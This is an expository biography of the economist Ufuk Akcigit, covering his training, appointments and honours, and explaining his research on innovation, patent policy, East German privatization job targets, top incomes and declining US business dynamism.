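# Ufuk Akcigit: education, career and work in growth economics

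## How did Akcigit come to study economic growth?

Ufuk Akcigit (born 1980) is a Turkish economist at the University of Chicago who studies how innovation by firms and inventors produces economic growth. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026 Team Members* (2026) lists him and Susan Athey of Stanford as the academic leads of the Bank's 2026 flagship study, which is about artificial intelligence. The study treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that firms in almost any industry can use, according to the Bank's *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (2026). Since graduate school, Akcigit has studied how new technology spreads from firms that have it to firms that lack it, and how this affects their incentives to innovate.

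### From Bursa to MIT

Akcigit was born in Germany to Turkish parents. He moved to Bursa, in north-western Turkey, at age four and went to middle and high school in Ankara. He earned a BA in economics at Koç University in Istanbul in 2003 and a PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2009. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Essays on Growth and Innovation Policies*, he writes that he had wanted an MIT doctorate since his undergraduate years and that Tayfun Sönmez, his adviser at Koç, was the first person to believe in him.

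His main adviser at MIT was Daron Acemoglu, who later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Akcigit was also Acemoglu's student and research assistant, and the two were writing together by 2006. Mikhail Golosov was his second supervisor. In his dissertation's acknowledgements, Akcigit also thanks Philippe Aghion, one of the two economists whose theory the dissertation extends.

The University of Chicago, in *Ufuk Akcigit Awarded Koç University Rahmi M. Koç Medal of Science* (2025), traces Akcigit's interest in economic growth to his experiences of Germany and Turkey. East and West Germany shared a language and a history but ended up with very different economies. The Turkey of his youth was changing fast, but ambition ran up against structural limits. According to the university, these experiences led him to ask why some nations innovate and prosper while others struggle to catch up.

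That account is plausible but hard to date. Akcigit left Germany around 1984, five years before the Berlin Wall fell, so he can hardly have seen the gap persist after reunification while he was a child there. He later studied the gap. In an interview with Falling Walls, *Breaking the Wall of Germany's Invisible Divide* (2026), he described an "invisible economic wall", with eastern workers still earning less and eastern firms still less productive. His dissertation, however, starts with Microsoft and the question of whether a company far ahead of its rivals should have to share what it knows.

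### The theory he inherited

Economists have long agreed that new technology drives long-run growth. But most older models took innovation as given, as the Stockholm School of Entrepreneurship (SSES) notes in *Why Entrepreneurship Just Won the Nobel Prize*. Endogenous growth theory explains long-run growth by the decisions of firms and people to innovate, so taxes, patents and competition can change the growth rate itself.

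Akcigit works in the branch of growth theory based on the ideas of Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist of the first half of the twentieth century. Schumpeter saw capitalism as a process of creative destruction, in which new products and firms displace older ones. Growth therefore brings losses for those displaced, and leading firms hold their position only temporarily.

Aghion and Peter Howitt turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1992, and received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the model as a ladder in *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). The firm with the best product holds a patent and charges more than its costs. Rivals can't copy the product, but they can invent a better one and take over the top rung. Firms do research in the hope of earning that profit. But the more research everyone does, the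 shorter each firm's stay at the top, and the balance between these two forces sets the rate of growth.

A market may produce too little research or too much. An innovator stops earning profits when a rival overtakes it, but society keeps using the knowledge, so firms have too little reason to invest. However, a newcomer with a slightly better product takes all of the incumbent's profit, a gain far larger than the improvement, and this "business stealing" can lead firms to do too much research. The right policy depends on which effect is stronger in a given market, and Akcigit spent much of his dissertation trying to answer that question more specifically.

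### Leader and follower

In the simplest versions of this theory, the newcomer overtakes the incumbent and the incumbent does no research, which doesn't describe Microsoft well. Aghion, Christopher Harris and John Vickers proposed an alternative in 1997, the step-by-step innovation model, and developed it with Howitt in 2001. In this model, two firms in an industry compete to improve their technology, and the laggard must catch up before it can lead. The leader also does research, because a longer lead means a higher profit.

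Acemoglu and Akcigit began working with this model while Akcigit was still a student. Their first draft, *State-Dependent Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (July 2006), is marked "Very Very Preliminary and Incomplete". It became the first chapter of Akcigit's dissertation and then a journal article, *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (2012). Acemoglu and Akcigit wanted a framework for judging orders like the European Commission's in 2004, which required Microsoft to share secret information about its software with competitors.

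Their model economy has many industries, each with two firms. The two make the same product and compete on price, so the firm with the lower cost serves the whole market. It charges what the product would cost its rival to make, since at any higher price the rival could undercut it.

For example, suppose each step up the ladder cuts a firm's unit cost by a factor of 1.1, and buyers spend the same total, say $100, whatever the price (unit-elastic demand). The follower can make a unit for $1, so the leader charges $1 and sells 100 units. If the leader is one step ahead, each unit costs it about 91 cents and it keeps $9 of the $100. If it is five steps ahead, each unit costs 62 cents and it keeps $38. In general, a leader n steps ahead keeps a share of 1 − 1.1^(−n).

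| Steps ahead | Leader's unit cost | Share of sales kept as profit | Added by one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 0% | 9.1 points |
| 1 | $0.91 | 9.1% | 8.3 points |
| 2 | $0.83 | 17.4% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | $0.75 | 24.9% | 6.8 points |
| 5 | $0.62 | 37.9% | 5.6 points |
| 10 | $0.39 | 61.4% | 3.5 points |

The last column is what matters for research. Profit rises with a firm's lead, but each step adds about 9% less than the one before, while the next innovation is just as hard to make. A leader ten steps ahead therefore has much less to gain from another success than either of two tied firms, which earn nothing until one gets ahead.

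A firm deciding how much to spend on research considers both next year's profit and how long it will hold its new position. Acemoglu and Akcigit prove that when firms look ahead in this way, research effort is still highest when they are level and falls as the leader pulls away, as long as patent rules are the same for everyone. In their benchmark, where a step improves technology by 5% instead of 10%, two level firms each innovate at a rate of 0.35 times a year, compared with 0.29 for a leader one step ahead.

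The follower earns nothing and does research only for the chance of catching up with the leader. In the basic version of the model, a single success closes the whole gap, so a firm ten steps behind puts as much effort into research as a firm one step behind (0.22 innovations a year in the benchmark). If the follower has to catch up one step at a time, a wide gap tends to discourage it too.

### Why the size of the gap should matter for patents

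The model represents patent protection by the rate at which patents expire. When the leader's patent expires, the follower copies the technology at no cost and the two firms are level again. Faster expiry makes a lead less valuable, so firms have less reason to do research. But it also returns industries sooner to the level state, where firms do the most research, and it lowers prices.

Acemoglu and Akcigit conclude that the law should give weak protection to a firm that is barely ahead and strong protection to a firm that is far ahead. In 2001, Aghion and his co-authors had conjectured the opposite, that the law should protect small leads and remove protection from large ones. That policy might seem to follow from the fact that the firms furthest ahead do the least research and charge the highest markups (the amount by which price exceeds the cost of one more unit, relative to that cost).

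Their reason is what they call the trickle-down of incentives. Strong patent protection for a three-step lead rewards a firm that has one, and it also gives firms one or two steps ahead a reason to extend their lead. Weak protection at one step adds to that incentive by making it less attractive to stay there. In a simplified version of the model, with leads capped at two steps, research by a leader one step ahead equals a constant plus η₁ − 2η₂, as long as the total is positive. Here η₁ and η₂ are the rates at which patents expire at leads of one and two steps. Raising η₁ alone increases that firm's research, but raising both by the same amount, as a uniform weakening of patents would, reduces it.

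The full model has no simple formula for the best policy, so Acemoglu and Akcigit searched for it by computer. Under the best policy in the basic version, patents at a lead of one step expire at a rate of 0.71 a year, giving them an average life of about 17 months. At two steps the rate is 0.08, or roughly 12 years, and from three steps on patents never expire. Annual growth rises from 1.86% under permanent patents for everyone to 2.04%, with fewer people working in research. Over 35 years, that difference would leave the economy about 6% larger. Weakening all patents uniformly did not help in this version.

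The results change somewhat when followers must catch up one step at a time. If patents last 50 years on average, competitors are then level in only 2% of industries. The best uniform policy shortens the average patent to about nine years. Growth falls from 2.5% to 2.3%, but welfare still rises because consumers gain so much from lower markups. If protection instead increases with the size of a firm's lead, growth returns to 2.5% and consumers still benefit.

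The direction of the result seems robust within the model, because it held when Acemoglu and Akcigit varied the size of a step from 1% to 20% and when they changed how readily research turns into innovation. The exact numbers are less reliable. They say they did not attempt a detailed calibration, and they compare economies that have already settled down under each policy, leaving out the transition. The model also assumes that each industry always has two firms, with no entrants. A real patent office would also have to measure the technology gap, which everyone in the model knows.

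The Microsoft case is also inconclusive. After the US Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998, research spending by Microsoft and other leading software firms fell relative to the industry average. The fall among rivals is odd, since the suit should have helped them, and a trickle-down effect might explain it. But Acemoglu and Akcigit concede that smaller firms may just have been spending more, or that something else caused the fall.

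In his dissertation, Akcigit gives a larger role to licensing, which lets a follower build on the leader's patented technology for a set fee that the leader cannot refuse. He reports that licensing raises growth from 1.86% to 2.58%. This is a much bigger gain than the published article finds from tailoring patents to the gap between leader and follower, although the comparison is loose because the two versions of the model differ. Licensing raises growth because followers no longer have to spend much of their research reinventing what the leader already has, so every firm's research can push the frontier forward.

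### Small firms and better inventions

Akcigit wrote the other two chapters alone, starting from data. Growth models commonly assumed that all innovations are the same size and that firms differ only in how often they innovate. He tested this by matching US patent records to Compustat, a database of company accounts. Smaller firms grew faster and did more research relative to their size. They also produced higher-quality innovations, which the usual assumption rules out. Compustat covers companies listed on the stock market, so the smaller firms were small relative to other listed companies, but the findings held up when he checked for bias from this selection of firms.

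In the third chapter, Akcigit proposes an explanation. Firms in his model choose both how ambitious an innovation to attempt and how hard to try. Because profits rise less than proportionally with size, a large firm gains less from a radical advance than a small one does, so it attempts less ambitious innovations. Akcigit estimated the model on the data and used it to compare research subsidies. All firms in the model do too little research because they ignore the benefits to others. The best policy subsidizes smaller firms at higher rates and does considerably better than a single rate for all.

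The chapters' support for strong patents for dominant leaders and extra money for small firms can be consistent, because the two policies work at different points. Patent protection that grows stronger with a firm's lead works largely by encouraging firms that have not yet built that lead. A subsidy pays for research now, and adds most to growth when the firm receiving it is likely to attempt something new. Akcigit returned to the contest between leader and follower a decade later, when he tried to explain why American business had become less dynamic.

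## What posts, affiliations and honours has he held?

Akcigit received his doctorate in June 2009 and started as an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania the following month. He moved to the University of Chicago in July 2015, still as an assistant professor. According to his curriculum vitae (Akcigit, 2019), he had visited Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research center, in autumn 2014 and the economics department the next spring.

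He became an associate professor with tenure in July 2018 and a full professor in July 2019. He was a visitor at Harvard for most of the year between the two promotions.

Akcigit is now the Arnold C. Harberger Professor in Economics and the College. He received this chair after his 2019 promotion, although some accounts treat the two as one event. His CV dated November 15, 2019 gives his title only as "Professor", and the chair is usually dated to 2020.

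Arnold Harberger, an American economist, taught at the University of Chicago for almost four decades. The "Harberger triangle", named after him, is the area on a supply-and-demand diagram that measures society's loss when a tax or a monopoly price prevents trades. Akcigit mostly studies a different harm from market power, the slower growth that results when dominant firms and their rivals innovate less.

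### Networks and employers

Biographies of Akcigit name many other institutions, most of which are research networks rather than employers. Their members work for universities and meet at conferences or share early drafts.

Akcigit's best-known affiliation is with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He joined as a faculty research fellow in September 2010 and became a research associate in September 2018, two months after he got tenure. He belongs to two NBER programs, one on Productivity, Innovation, and Entrepreneurship and the other on Economic Fluctuations and Growth, according to NBER's *Featured Researcher* (2025). Many of his papers first came out as NBER working papers. These are written by affiliated economists, and the label doesn't imply peer review or endorsement by the NBER.

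Akcigit joined the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a similar network with European roots, in 2016. His CV also lists affiliations with CESifo, a network run from Munich, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, both from September 2019. Koç University, where he earned his first degree, made him a distinguished research fellow in 2016.

Such lists also go out of date. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Ufuk Akcigit* page lists the Harberger chair alongside the NBER rank he no longer held by 2018. The Humboldt Foundation's *Prof. Dr. Ufuk Akcigit* page lists him at the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), in eastern Germany, with a rank equivalent to associate professor. He is a research professor at Halle and heads a group there, but his professorship is in Chicago.

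### A laboratory for economics

At Chicago he founded the Akcigit Research Team, which he runs like a laboratory. The team works with large datasets, many of them administrative microdata. These are government records of individual people or firms, such as payroll or tax files, that researchers can use under restrictions. Following an inventor from school to a patent to a company, for example, requires getting permission to use several sets of records, cleaning them and matching the names. That is a lot of work for one professor, and a team can use the result for more than one paper.

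On his 2019 CV, Akcigit lists 20 current and former doctoral students, some of whom he advised only as a committee member. Eleven of the 20 also appear there as co-authors of his papers or work in progress. One is Sina Ates, who later became an economist at the Federal Reserve and Akcigit's partner in his research on business dynamism. Chicago's economics department gave Akcigit its Best Adviser Award in 2016.

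### The award that paid for a research group

The Max Planck-Humboldt Research Award brings researchers from abroad to German institutions for limited stays. Germany's federal research ministry provides €1.5 million for the winner's research and €80,000 for the winner personally. The Max Planck Society, which gives the award with the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, cited Akcigit's "outstanding achievements in the field of macroeconomics" in *Two US social scientists honoured with prestigious prize* (2019).

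The award dates from 2019, according to both awarding bodies, although the World Bank's biography gives 2021 and the University of Chicago's *Ufuk Akcigit* page gives 2018. The ceremony took place in Berlin on November 5, 2019, and the funding began on January 1, 2020.

Akcigit used the money to set up a group at Halle on the economic gap between East and West Germany. IWH's *The Economic Gap between East and West Germany* describes the group's three projects. The main one is about the Treuhandanstalt, the agency that privatized East German firms after reunification. The group wants to know whether the agency put the right people in charge, and how eastern firms would be doing today if only the most talented entrepreneurs had taken them over. In the second project, the group studies why people start fewer highly innovative firms in the east, and what migrants contribute to growth in Germany.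 The third is about the slowdown in productivity growth across Europe.

### What job guarantees did to East German firms

One study from this work concerns employment targets in the privatization contracts. The Treuhandanstalt often made buyers promise to employ a certain number of people and to pay a penalty for each worker below that number. More than 18,000 contracts had such targets, covering over 900,000 workers. Governments still make similar deals. When General Electric bought the French company Alstom's energy business in 2014, it promised France 1,000 new jobs and agreed to pay €50,000 for each one it failed to create.

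Akcigit, Alp and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to Grow*, begin with a model of how a firm responds. Suppose it pays each worker a wage w, has promised T jobs and owes a penalty p for each job missing. If it employs L people, fewer than it promised, its total cost is

wL + p(T − L) = (w − p)L + pT.

The right-hand side is what the firm would pay if the government subsidized each worker by p and charged the firm a fixed fee of pT. For example, with a wage of 40,000 marks, a penalty of 10,000 and a target of 100 jobs (invented figures), another worker costs the firm only 30,000 marks net, because hiring one avoids a penalty. But the firm also pays a fixed fee of 1 million marks.

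The fixed cost drives the least productive firms out of business. The remaining firms hire more people than they otherwise would, including some who add less than 40,000 marks of output. Akcigit and his co-authors call this split "polarization". The extra hiring ends when the commitment does, but a firm can also avoid the penalty by becoming productive enough to need all 100 workers, and that productivity gain can last.

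Testing this is hard because the agency may have set high targets for firms it expected to grow anyway. The study therefore uses differences among the officials who negotiated the sales. Some regularly demanded targets above a firm's current employment ("binding" targets), while others rarely did. Firms seem to have been assigned to officials almost at random. Consistent with this, firms' balance sheets from before privatization show no meaningful relation to how strict their official was. Comparing firms that had strict officials with firms that had lenient ones thus gives an estimate of the effect of the targets themselves.

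The commitments lasted three years on average. By the study's estimates, a binding target raised a firm's annual employment growth by 25 percentage points and its annual productivity growth by 10 points during that time. It also raised the firm's chance of closing by 1.1 points a year. Firms with binding targets patented more, and the effect was strongest among those that started out least productive.

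There are two obvious objections to these large effects. Officials also negotiated the price, investment promises and financial support, so a strict official might have changed a firm in other ways. Weak firms were also more likely to close, which alone might have made the survivors look productive. The results held up when the economists accounted for officials' habits on the other terms and corrected for closures in several ways. Still, the estimates mainly describe firms whose contract depended on which official they were assigned, so they may not apply equally to all 18,000 contracts.

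### A conclusion that changed

The study's conclusions about the policy have changed considerably between drafts. The first version estimated effects of 22 points on employment growth and 14 points on productivity growth, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Committing to Grow* (2023). In a simulation without the targets, total employment in the firms was 15% lower after ten years. The institute's summary presented the targets as a way to help eastern firms catch up.

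The 2024 version kept the 15% figure but emphasized the costs more. Targets left too many workers in the wrong firms, which reduced output by about 1.8%. Subsidizing productivity improvements directly would have avoided that waste and produced twice the lasting gain in jobs, although more slowly.

Both results came from simulations, and the 2024 simulations held wages fixed. Akcigit and his co-authors justified this by pointing to high unemployment and rigid wages in the east, but they acknowledged that letting wages adjust could change the numbers. In a revision dated April 2026, Akcigit, Alp and colleagues (2026) use a model of the whole economy and reach the opposite conclusion. They find that targets reduce unemployment at first, but the gains later turn into losses as badly placed workers and weaker incentives to invest slow productivity growth, and welfare falls. Their results in the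 version now in press are slightly more favourable, with targets raising welfare in the short run but bringing no lasting gain.

The evidence on individual firms can still be right. Comparing firms shows how a target changes the firm that has it, but it can miss harm that spreads to all firms, such as higher wages or a shortage of workers. The study therefore gives good reason to think job targets pushed some firms to improve, but it no longer supports using them to make a region richer in the long run.

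### Other honours

The table lists his main awards and fellowships other than the German one. The dates up to 2017 come from Akcigit's CV, and those for 2021 and 2022 come from his biography at the Becker Friedman Institute.

| Year | Honour | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Junior Faculty Fellowship | Kauffman Foundation |
| 2016 | Excellence Award in Global Economic Affairs | Kiel Institute |
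| 2017 | CAREER grant | National Science Foundation (NSF) |
| 2021 | Guggenheim Fellowship | John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation |
| 2021 | Fellow of the Econometric Society | Econometric Society |
| 2022 | Global Economy Prize | Kiel Institute |
| 2022 | Sakıp Sabancı International Research Award | Sabancı University |
| 2025 | Rahmi M. Koç Medal of Science | Koç University |

The Kauffman and CAREER awards are grants for researchers early in their careers, so they were given partly for work he had yet to do. For the CAREER grant, 2017 is a better date than the World Bank's 2015, which probably comes from confusion with a separate NSF research grant that his CV lists for that year.

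Akcigit's Turkish honours include the Sabancı and Koç awards, the 2019 Asaf Savaş Akat Economics Prize and elected membership of the Turkish Science Academy. The Koç medal goes to scholars of Turkish origin under 50. Akcigit received it at 45, for what the University of Chicago describes as groundbreaking contributions to the social sciences. He was the first Koç University graduate to win the medal, and Acemoglu, his adviser at MIT, had won it before him.

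## Which research made his name, and with whom did he do it?

Most of the papers that made Akcigit's name have co-authors, and the same few names recur.

### Two kinds of innovation: William Kerr

Akcigit's dissertation compared small and large firms only among publicly traded companies. He and William Kerr, an economist at Harvard Business School, then studied patenting firms of every size. They matched US patents to the Census Bureau's registry of private employers, which gave them 23,927 firms with at least one patent from 1982 to 1997. The median firm had about 70 employees.

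In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (2018), Akcigit and Kerr distinguish internal innovation, which improves a product the firm already sells, from external innovation, which gives the firm a product it did not have before, usually at another firm's expense. A razor company innovates internally when it designs a sharper blade and externally when it brings out a better toothbrush than the market leader's. A start-up has no products to improve, so all its innovation is external.

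Patents give a rough way to tell the two apart, because each patent cites the earlier ones it builds on. Akcigit and Kerr count a patent as internal if at least half of its citations are to the firm's own earlier patents. By that rule, 21.5% were internal. Other firms later cited the external patents more often, which suggests these were bigger advances.

In the model, a firm is a bundle of products. A firm with ten products has ten things to improve, so its internal innovation grows in proportion to its size. It is less obvious that it should also be ten times as good as a one-product firm at invading other markets. An influential earlier model, by Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum, assumed that it was. Akcigit and Kerr let the data decide, mainly by using how much more slowly large firms grow. (A firm with 10% more employees grew about 0.35 percentage points a year less.)

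They found that external innovation gets somewhat harder with size. They estimated that to match a one-product firm's rate of external innovation per product, a firm with n products must spend n^0.21 times as much on each, or about 26% more with three products and about 46% more with six. Large firms therefore do relatively less external innovation. The share of a firm's innovations that are major advances is about 10% lower at the 90th percentile of firm size than at the median, and 16% lower at the 99th.

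The model does not explain where the extra cost comes from. Akcigit and Kerr mention limits on how much managers can oversee and the rigidity of big organizations as possible causes, but they can't distinguish between the two with their estimates.

They then split annual growth of about 1% among its sources:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 0.20 | 19.8% |
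| Incumbents winning new products | 0.55 | 54.5% |
| New firms | 0.26 | 25.7% |

In the estimated model, internal innovations make up a quarter of all innovations but contribute only a fifth of growth, because each one raises quality by 5.1%, compared with an average of 6.9% for external ones. The remaining growth, about four-fifths, comes from creative destruction.

Other economists dispute that figure. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Pete Klenow, in *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, used data on jobs instead of patents and concluded that firms' improvements to their own products matter more than creative destruction. They reasoned that if firms often took products from one another, more firms would have very large rises or falls in employment than actually do. Akcigit knew the argument early, as the paper's discussant at a Yale conference in 2014. Some of the disagreement may come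 from the citation rule, because Akcigit and Kerr would count a firm's improvement to its own product as external if it cited mostly other people's patents.

### What subsidies to incumbents do

If growth depends on firms replacing one another, a government that props up existing firms may slow it. Such support is common. The European Union spent about €1.18 trillion on bailouts and industrial policy in 2010, or 9.6% of its GDP.

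*Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (2018) examines how this kind of support affects innovation. Akcigit wrote it with Acemoglu, Harun Alp, Nicholas Bloom and, again, Kerr. They estimated their model on US firms that accounted for over 98% of industrial research from 1987 to 1997.

The model has two types of firm, and the high type is about 26% better at innovating. About 93% of new firms start as the high type, but they lose that status at a rate of about 21% a year and never regain it, so they keep it for roughly five years on average. As a result, low-type firms run 55% of all product lines and high-type firms only 6%. The remaining lines are idle because their technology is too unproductive to cover the overheads.

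Research and overheads, such as management and back-office work, both need skilled workers, whose supply is fixed. If the government pays part of incumbents' overheads, the subsidy makes the most difference to product lines that are about to close, and low-type firms own a disproportionate number of those. The lines stay open and keep their skilled staff, which raises skilled wages. Research becomes more expensive for everyone, and high-type firms innovate less.

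The table shows how policies change growth and welfare in the model. A welfare change of +1% is as good for people as consuming 1% more every year.

| Policy | Annual growth | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26% | – |
| Subsidy to incumbents' overheads (1% of GDP) | 2.24% | −0.2% |
| Subsidy to new firms (1% of GDP) | 2.25% | −1.6% |
| Subsidy to incumbents' research (1% of GDP) | 2.34% | +0.6% |
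| Best research subsidy for incumbents (39%) | 2.51% | +1.2% |
| Best tax on incumbents' overheads (69%) | 2.54% | +1.4% |
| Planner who can tell the two types apart | 2.94% | +4.5% |

Subsidizing overheads lowers growth by only 0.02 percentage points. The gain from taxing them is more striking. The tax pushes out the weakest product lines and frees their skilled workers for research. Acemoglu and colleagues present this as much better than subsidizing research, which also helps low-type firms survive, but by their own figures a large research subsidy does nearly as well. The tax does have the advantage of raising revenue, and the model leaves out the cost of raising taxes to pay for a subsidy.

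The case for the tax also depends heavily on who does the overhead work. In one variation of the model, more than half of these workers are unskilled and can't move into research. The best tax then falls to 9%, growth rises only from 2.23% to 2.26%, and the welfare gain is just 0.02%. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that supporting incumbents helps growth, but much weaker reason to tax them heavily.

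### Innovation and the top 1%: Philippe Aghion

Akcigit and Aghion also worked on the theory itself, writing three surveys of Schumpeterian growth theory with Peter Howitt in 2014 and 2015. With John Van Reenen of the London School of Economics, Akcigit edited *The Economics of Creative Destruction* (2023), a collection of work by many economists on the ideas of Aghion and Howitt, who shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Some biographies date the book to 2021 and call its two editors co-authors.

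His best-known empirical paper with Aghion is *Innovation and top income inequality* (2019), co-written with Antonin Bergeaud, Richard Blundell and David Hémous. They asked whether innovation helped to cause the rise in top incomes in the United States.

In their model, an innovator can charge a high markup until others copy its product, so for a while more of the economy's income goes to business owners. Owners normally pass their firms on to their children, but when a newcomer innovates, a worker's child takes an owner's place. Innovation by newcomers should therefore raise both the top income share and social mobility.

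They tested this by following US states over several decades. When a state's inventors produced more highly cited patents, its top 1% took a larger share of the state's income two years later. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues reported in their April 2016 manuscript that an increase of one standard deviation in innovation was associated with a top income share about 4% higher. The same increase in the size of the financial sector was associated with a share about 2% higher.

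Such a correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. Inequality could affect innovation if, for example, rich business owners lobbied to keep newcomers out. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes innovation in a state but has no other connection with its top incomes. They chose seats on the Senate Appropriations Committee, which allocates federal money, because its members tend to steer research funds to universities in their own states. Seats open up when members die, retire or lose elections, and are filled largely by seniority, so a state does not gain one because its economy is doing well.

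By this method, 1% more patents per person raises the top 1%'s share of income by 0.24%. Growth in patenting would then account for about 24% of the rise in that share in the average state between 1980 and 2005. In an earlier draft (2015), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues estimated 17% for 1975 to 2010.

Committee members also secure defense contracts and highways for their states, which could make local business owners rich without any innovation. The economists controlled for both kinds of spending. They also built a second instrument for each state from innovation in other states whose patents its inventors tend to cite, and the two instruments produced compatible results.

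The occupations of top earners are harder to reconcile with a large role for innovation. The top 1%'s share of national income grew by 11.2 percentage points between 1979 and 2005, but entrepreneurs, scientists, and people in technical and business-operations jobs accounted for only 1.37 of those points. Most of the rest went to financiers, lawyers and executives. Aghion and colleagues reply that some of these people profit from innovation too, which is reasonable but hard to measure. So the evidence that innovation raises top incomes is stronger than the evidence that it explains a quarter of the rise.

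Innovation's link with the top 1%'s share of income disappeared after about three years, and innovation had no significant link with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across the whole population. Both results fit a theory in which rivals soon copy or overtake an innovator.

To study social mobility, they compared 569 local labor markets. Children from the poorest fifth of families were more likely to reach the richest fifth by about age 30 in places with more patents per person. New innovators accounted for most of this link, and it was weaker where lobbying was more intense. However, this part of the paper compares places at one point in time and uses no instrumental variable. Places with good schools, for example, might have both more inventors and more mobility.

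High incomes may partly reward innovation, so Akcigit and Stefanie Stantcheva of Harvard have studied whether taxing them discourages it. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), they and Salomé Baslandze found that top tax rates influence where the most successful inventors live, and that foreign inventors respond much more than domestic ones. With John Grigsby and Tom Nicholas, they found that higher taxes reduced the number of inventions in US states over the twentieth century, partly because inventors moved elsewhere.

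### Why American business slowed down: Sina Ates

Akcigit sat on Ates's doctoral committee at Pennsylvania, where Ates finished his doctorate in 2015. In their joint work, they use the contest between leader and follower to study the recent history of the US economy.

*Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (Akcigit and Ates, 2021) brings together trends that economists had mostly studied separately. Since about 1980, market concentration, markups and the profit share of national income have all risen. Workers' share of income has fallen, and more so in industries where concentration rose more. The productivity gap between leading firms and the rest has widened. Fewer new firms enter, and young firms account for less of the economy. Jobs move between firms more slowly, and firms' growth rates differ less than they used to.

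Any one of these trends is easy to explain alone, so Akcigit and Ates looked for a cause that would produce them together and proposed slower knowledge diffusion. In the step-by-step innovation model, when followers catch up less often, more industries have an entrenched leader and fewer have two evenly matched firms. Concentration and markups then rise even if no firm changes its behavior, which Akcigit and Ates call the composition effect.

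Firms do change their behavior, though, which is the incentive effect. A longer-lasting lead encourages research by firms that might gain one, but it gives newcomers that expect to stay behind less reason to enter.

Akcigit and Ates (2023), in *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, then compared slower diffusion with three other possible causes: lower corporate taxes, more generous research subsidies and higher entry costs. They fitted a model to the US economy and worked out how the economy would change over time under each cause. Tax cuts and research subsidies make innovation more profitable, so they are unlikely reasons for a fall in entry. Higher entry costs could explain the fall in entry but not so easily the growing gap between existing firms. Akcigit and Ates concluded that slower diffusion played the dominant role.

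That conclusion comes from a model in which the economists can vary the rate of diffusion. Slower diffusion fits the facts better than the alternatives they tried, but this is weaker evidence than observing diffusion slow down. Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco (2023), in *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, reproduced most of the facts with a quite different model, a simulation of many interacting firms. Their result makes the explanation less dependent on one set of equations, but it too is evidence only of what could have happened.

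Akcigit and Ates looked for more direct evidence in patents. The firms with the most patents have won a growing share of new ones. Patents have also changed, especially since 2000, in ways that suggest market leaders use them to stop knowledge from spreading. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, large firms can also buy a promising patent and shelve the technology, so nobody benefits from it.

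The diagnosis is in some tension with the 2012 article in which Akcigit and Acemoglu favored strong patents for firms far ahead of their rivals. But that article's model had no entrants, and the fall in entry is one of the main things Akcigit and Ates wanted to explain.

Akcigit has stood by the argument since. In *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023) again blamed weaker diffusion and wrote that the slowdown had become even more striking since the 2000s. Akcigit told Fortune (2023) that summer that the problems had not gone away.

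### A rival explanation

One of the main alternatives comes from his collaborators. Aghion and Bergeaud, with Timo Boppart, Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li, set it out in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (2023). In their theory, some firms are better run and can make any product more cheaply, but the overhead cost of managing many products stops them from taking over more markets. Information technology cut that cost, so the efficient firms expanded into more markets.

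Growth rises at first, while these firms are expanding. After that, a firm that takes over a product is more likely to face an efficient rival, which limits the markup it can charge, so firms have less reason to innovate. Concentration rises and growth eventually falls, even though knowledge spreads as easily as before.

The two theories differ on what happens inside a given firm. If followers have stopped catching up, leaders pull further ahead and their markups should tend to rise. If efficient firms have spread, each firm's markup should fall, and the average rises only because sales have shifted toward firms with high markups. Aghion and his co-authors point out that labor's share of income has risen within US firms while sales have moved to firms where that share is low, which favors the second theory, their own. Markups are harder to use as evidence because economists have to estimate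 them.

The timing also gives the information technology theory some support, because US productivity growth sped up for about a decade from the mid-1990s and then slowed, as the theory implies. The concentration of patents in a few firms doesn't help much to decide between the two theories, because a firm that spreads into more markets would probably patent more too.

A better test would measure how fast lagging firms catch up with the leaders in their industry, and whether that has changed. Comparing industries would also help. Retailers hold few patents but use a lot of information technology, so if concentration rose as much in retail as in patent-heavy industries, hoarded patents could not be the main cause. Even then, diffusion might have slowed for other reasons, for example because leading retailers keep their software and customer data to themselves. Both theories could be partly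 right, and there are others. At a conference in 2019, Akcigit discussed a paper by Hugo Hopenhayn, Julian Neira and Rish Singhania, who trace rising concentration and falling entry to slower population growth.

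## What are his present roles, and what has he said about AI?

Akcigit holds a chair at the University of Chicago, where he also helps run the Growth Academy and the Global Center for Economic Growth. Sources differ on whether he is director or co-director, and the World Bank calls him co-director of the academy. According to his February 2026 World Bank biography, he is a lead academic adviser to the Bank's Institute for Economic Development and a member of its board. He also sits on a council that advises the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on entrepreneurship and growth.

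### From the middle-income trap to AI

His most visible policy work has been on the World Bank's annual World Development Report. He was lead academic for the 2024 edition, on the middle-income trap, in which countries grow out of poverty but slow down before they become rich. The Bank argued that poor countries can grow by investing, but that middle-income countries must also adopt and spread foreign technology, and only then innovate themselves. It also urged governments to stop established firms from blocking newcomers. The advice resembles the step-by-step innovation model from Akcigit's dissertation, with countries in place of firms.

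He shared the academic lead on the 2026 edition, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (published August 4, 2026), with Susan Athey, who had recently been chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. Gaurav Nayyar, a Bank economist, directed a large team, so the conclusions are the Bank's, and Akcigit may not hold all of them.

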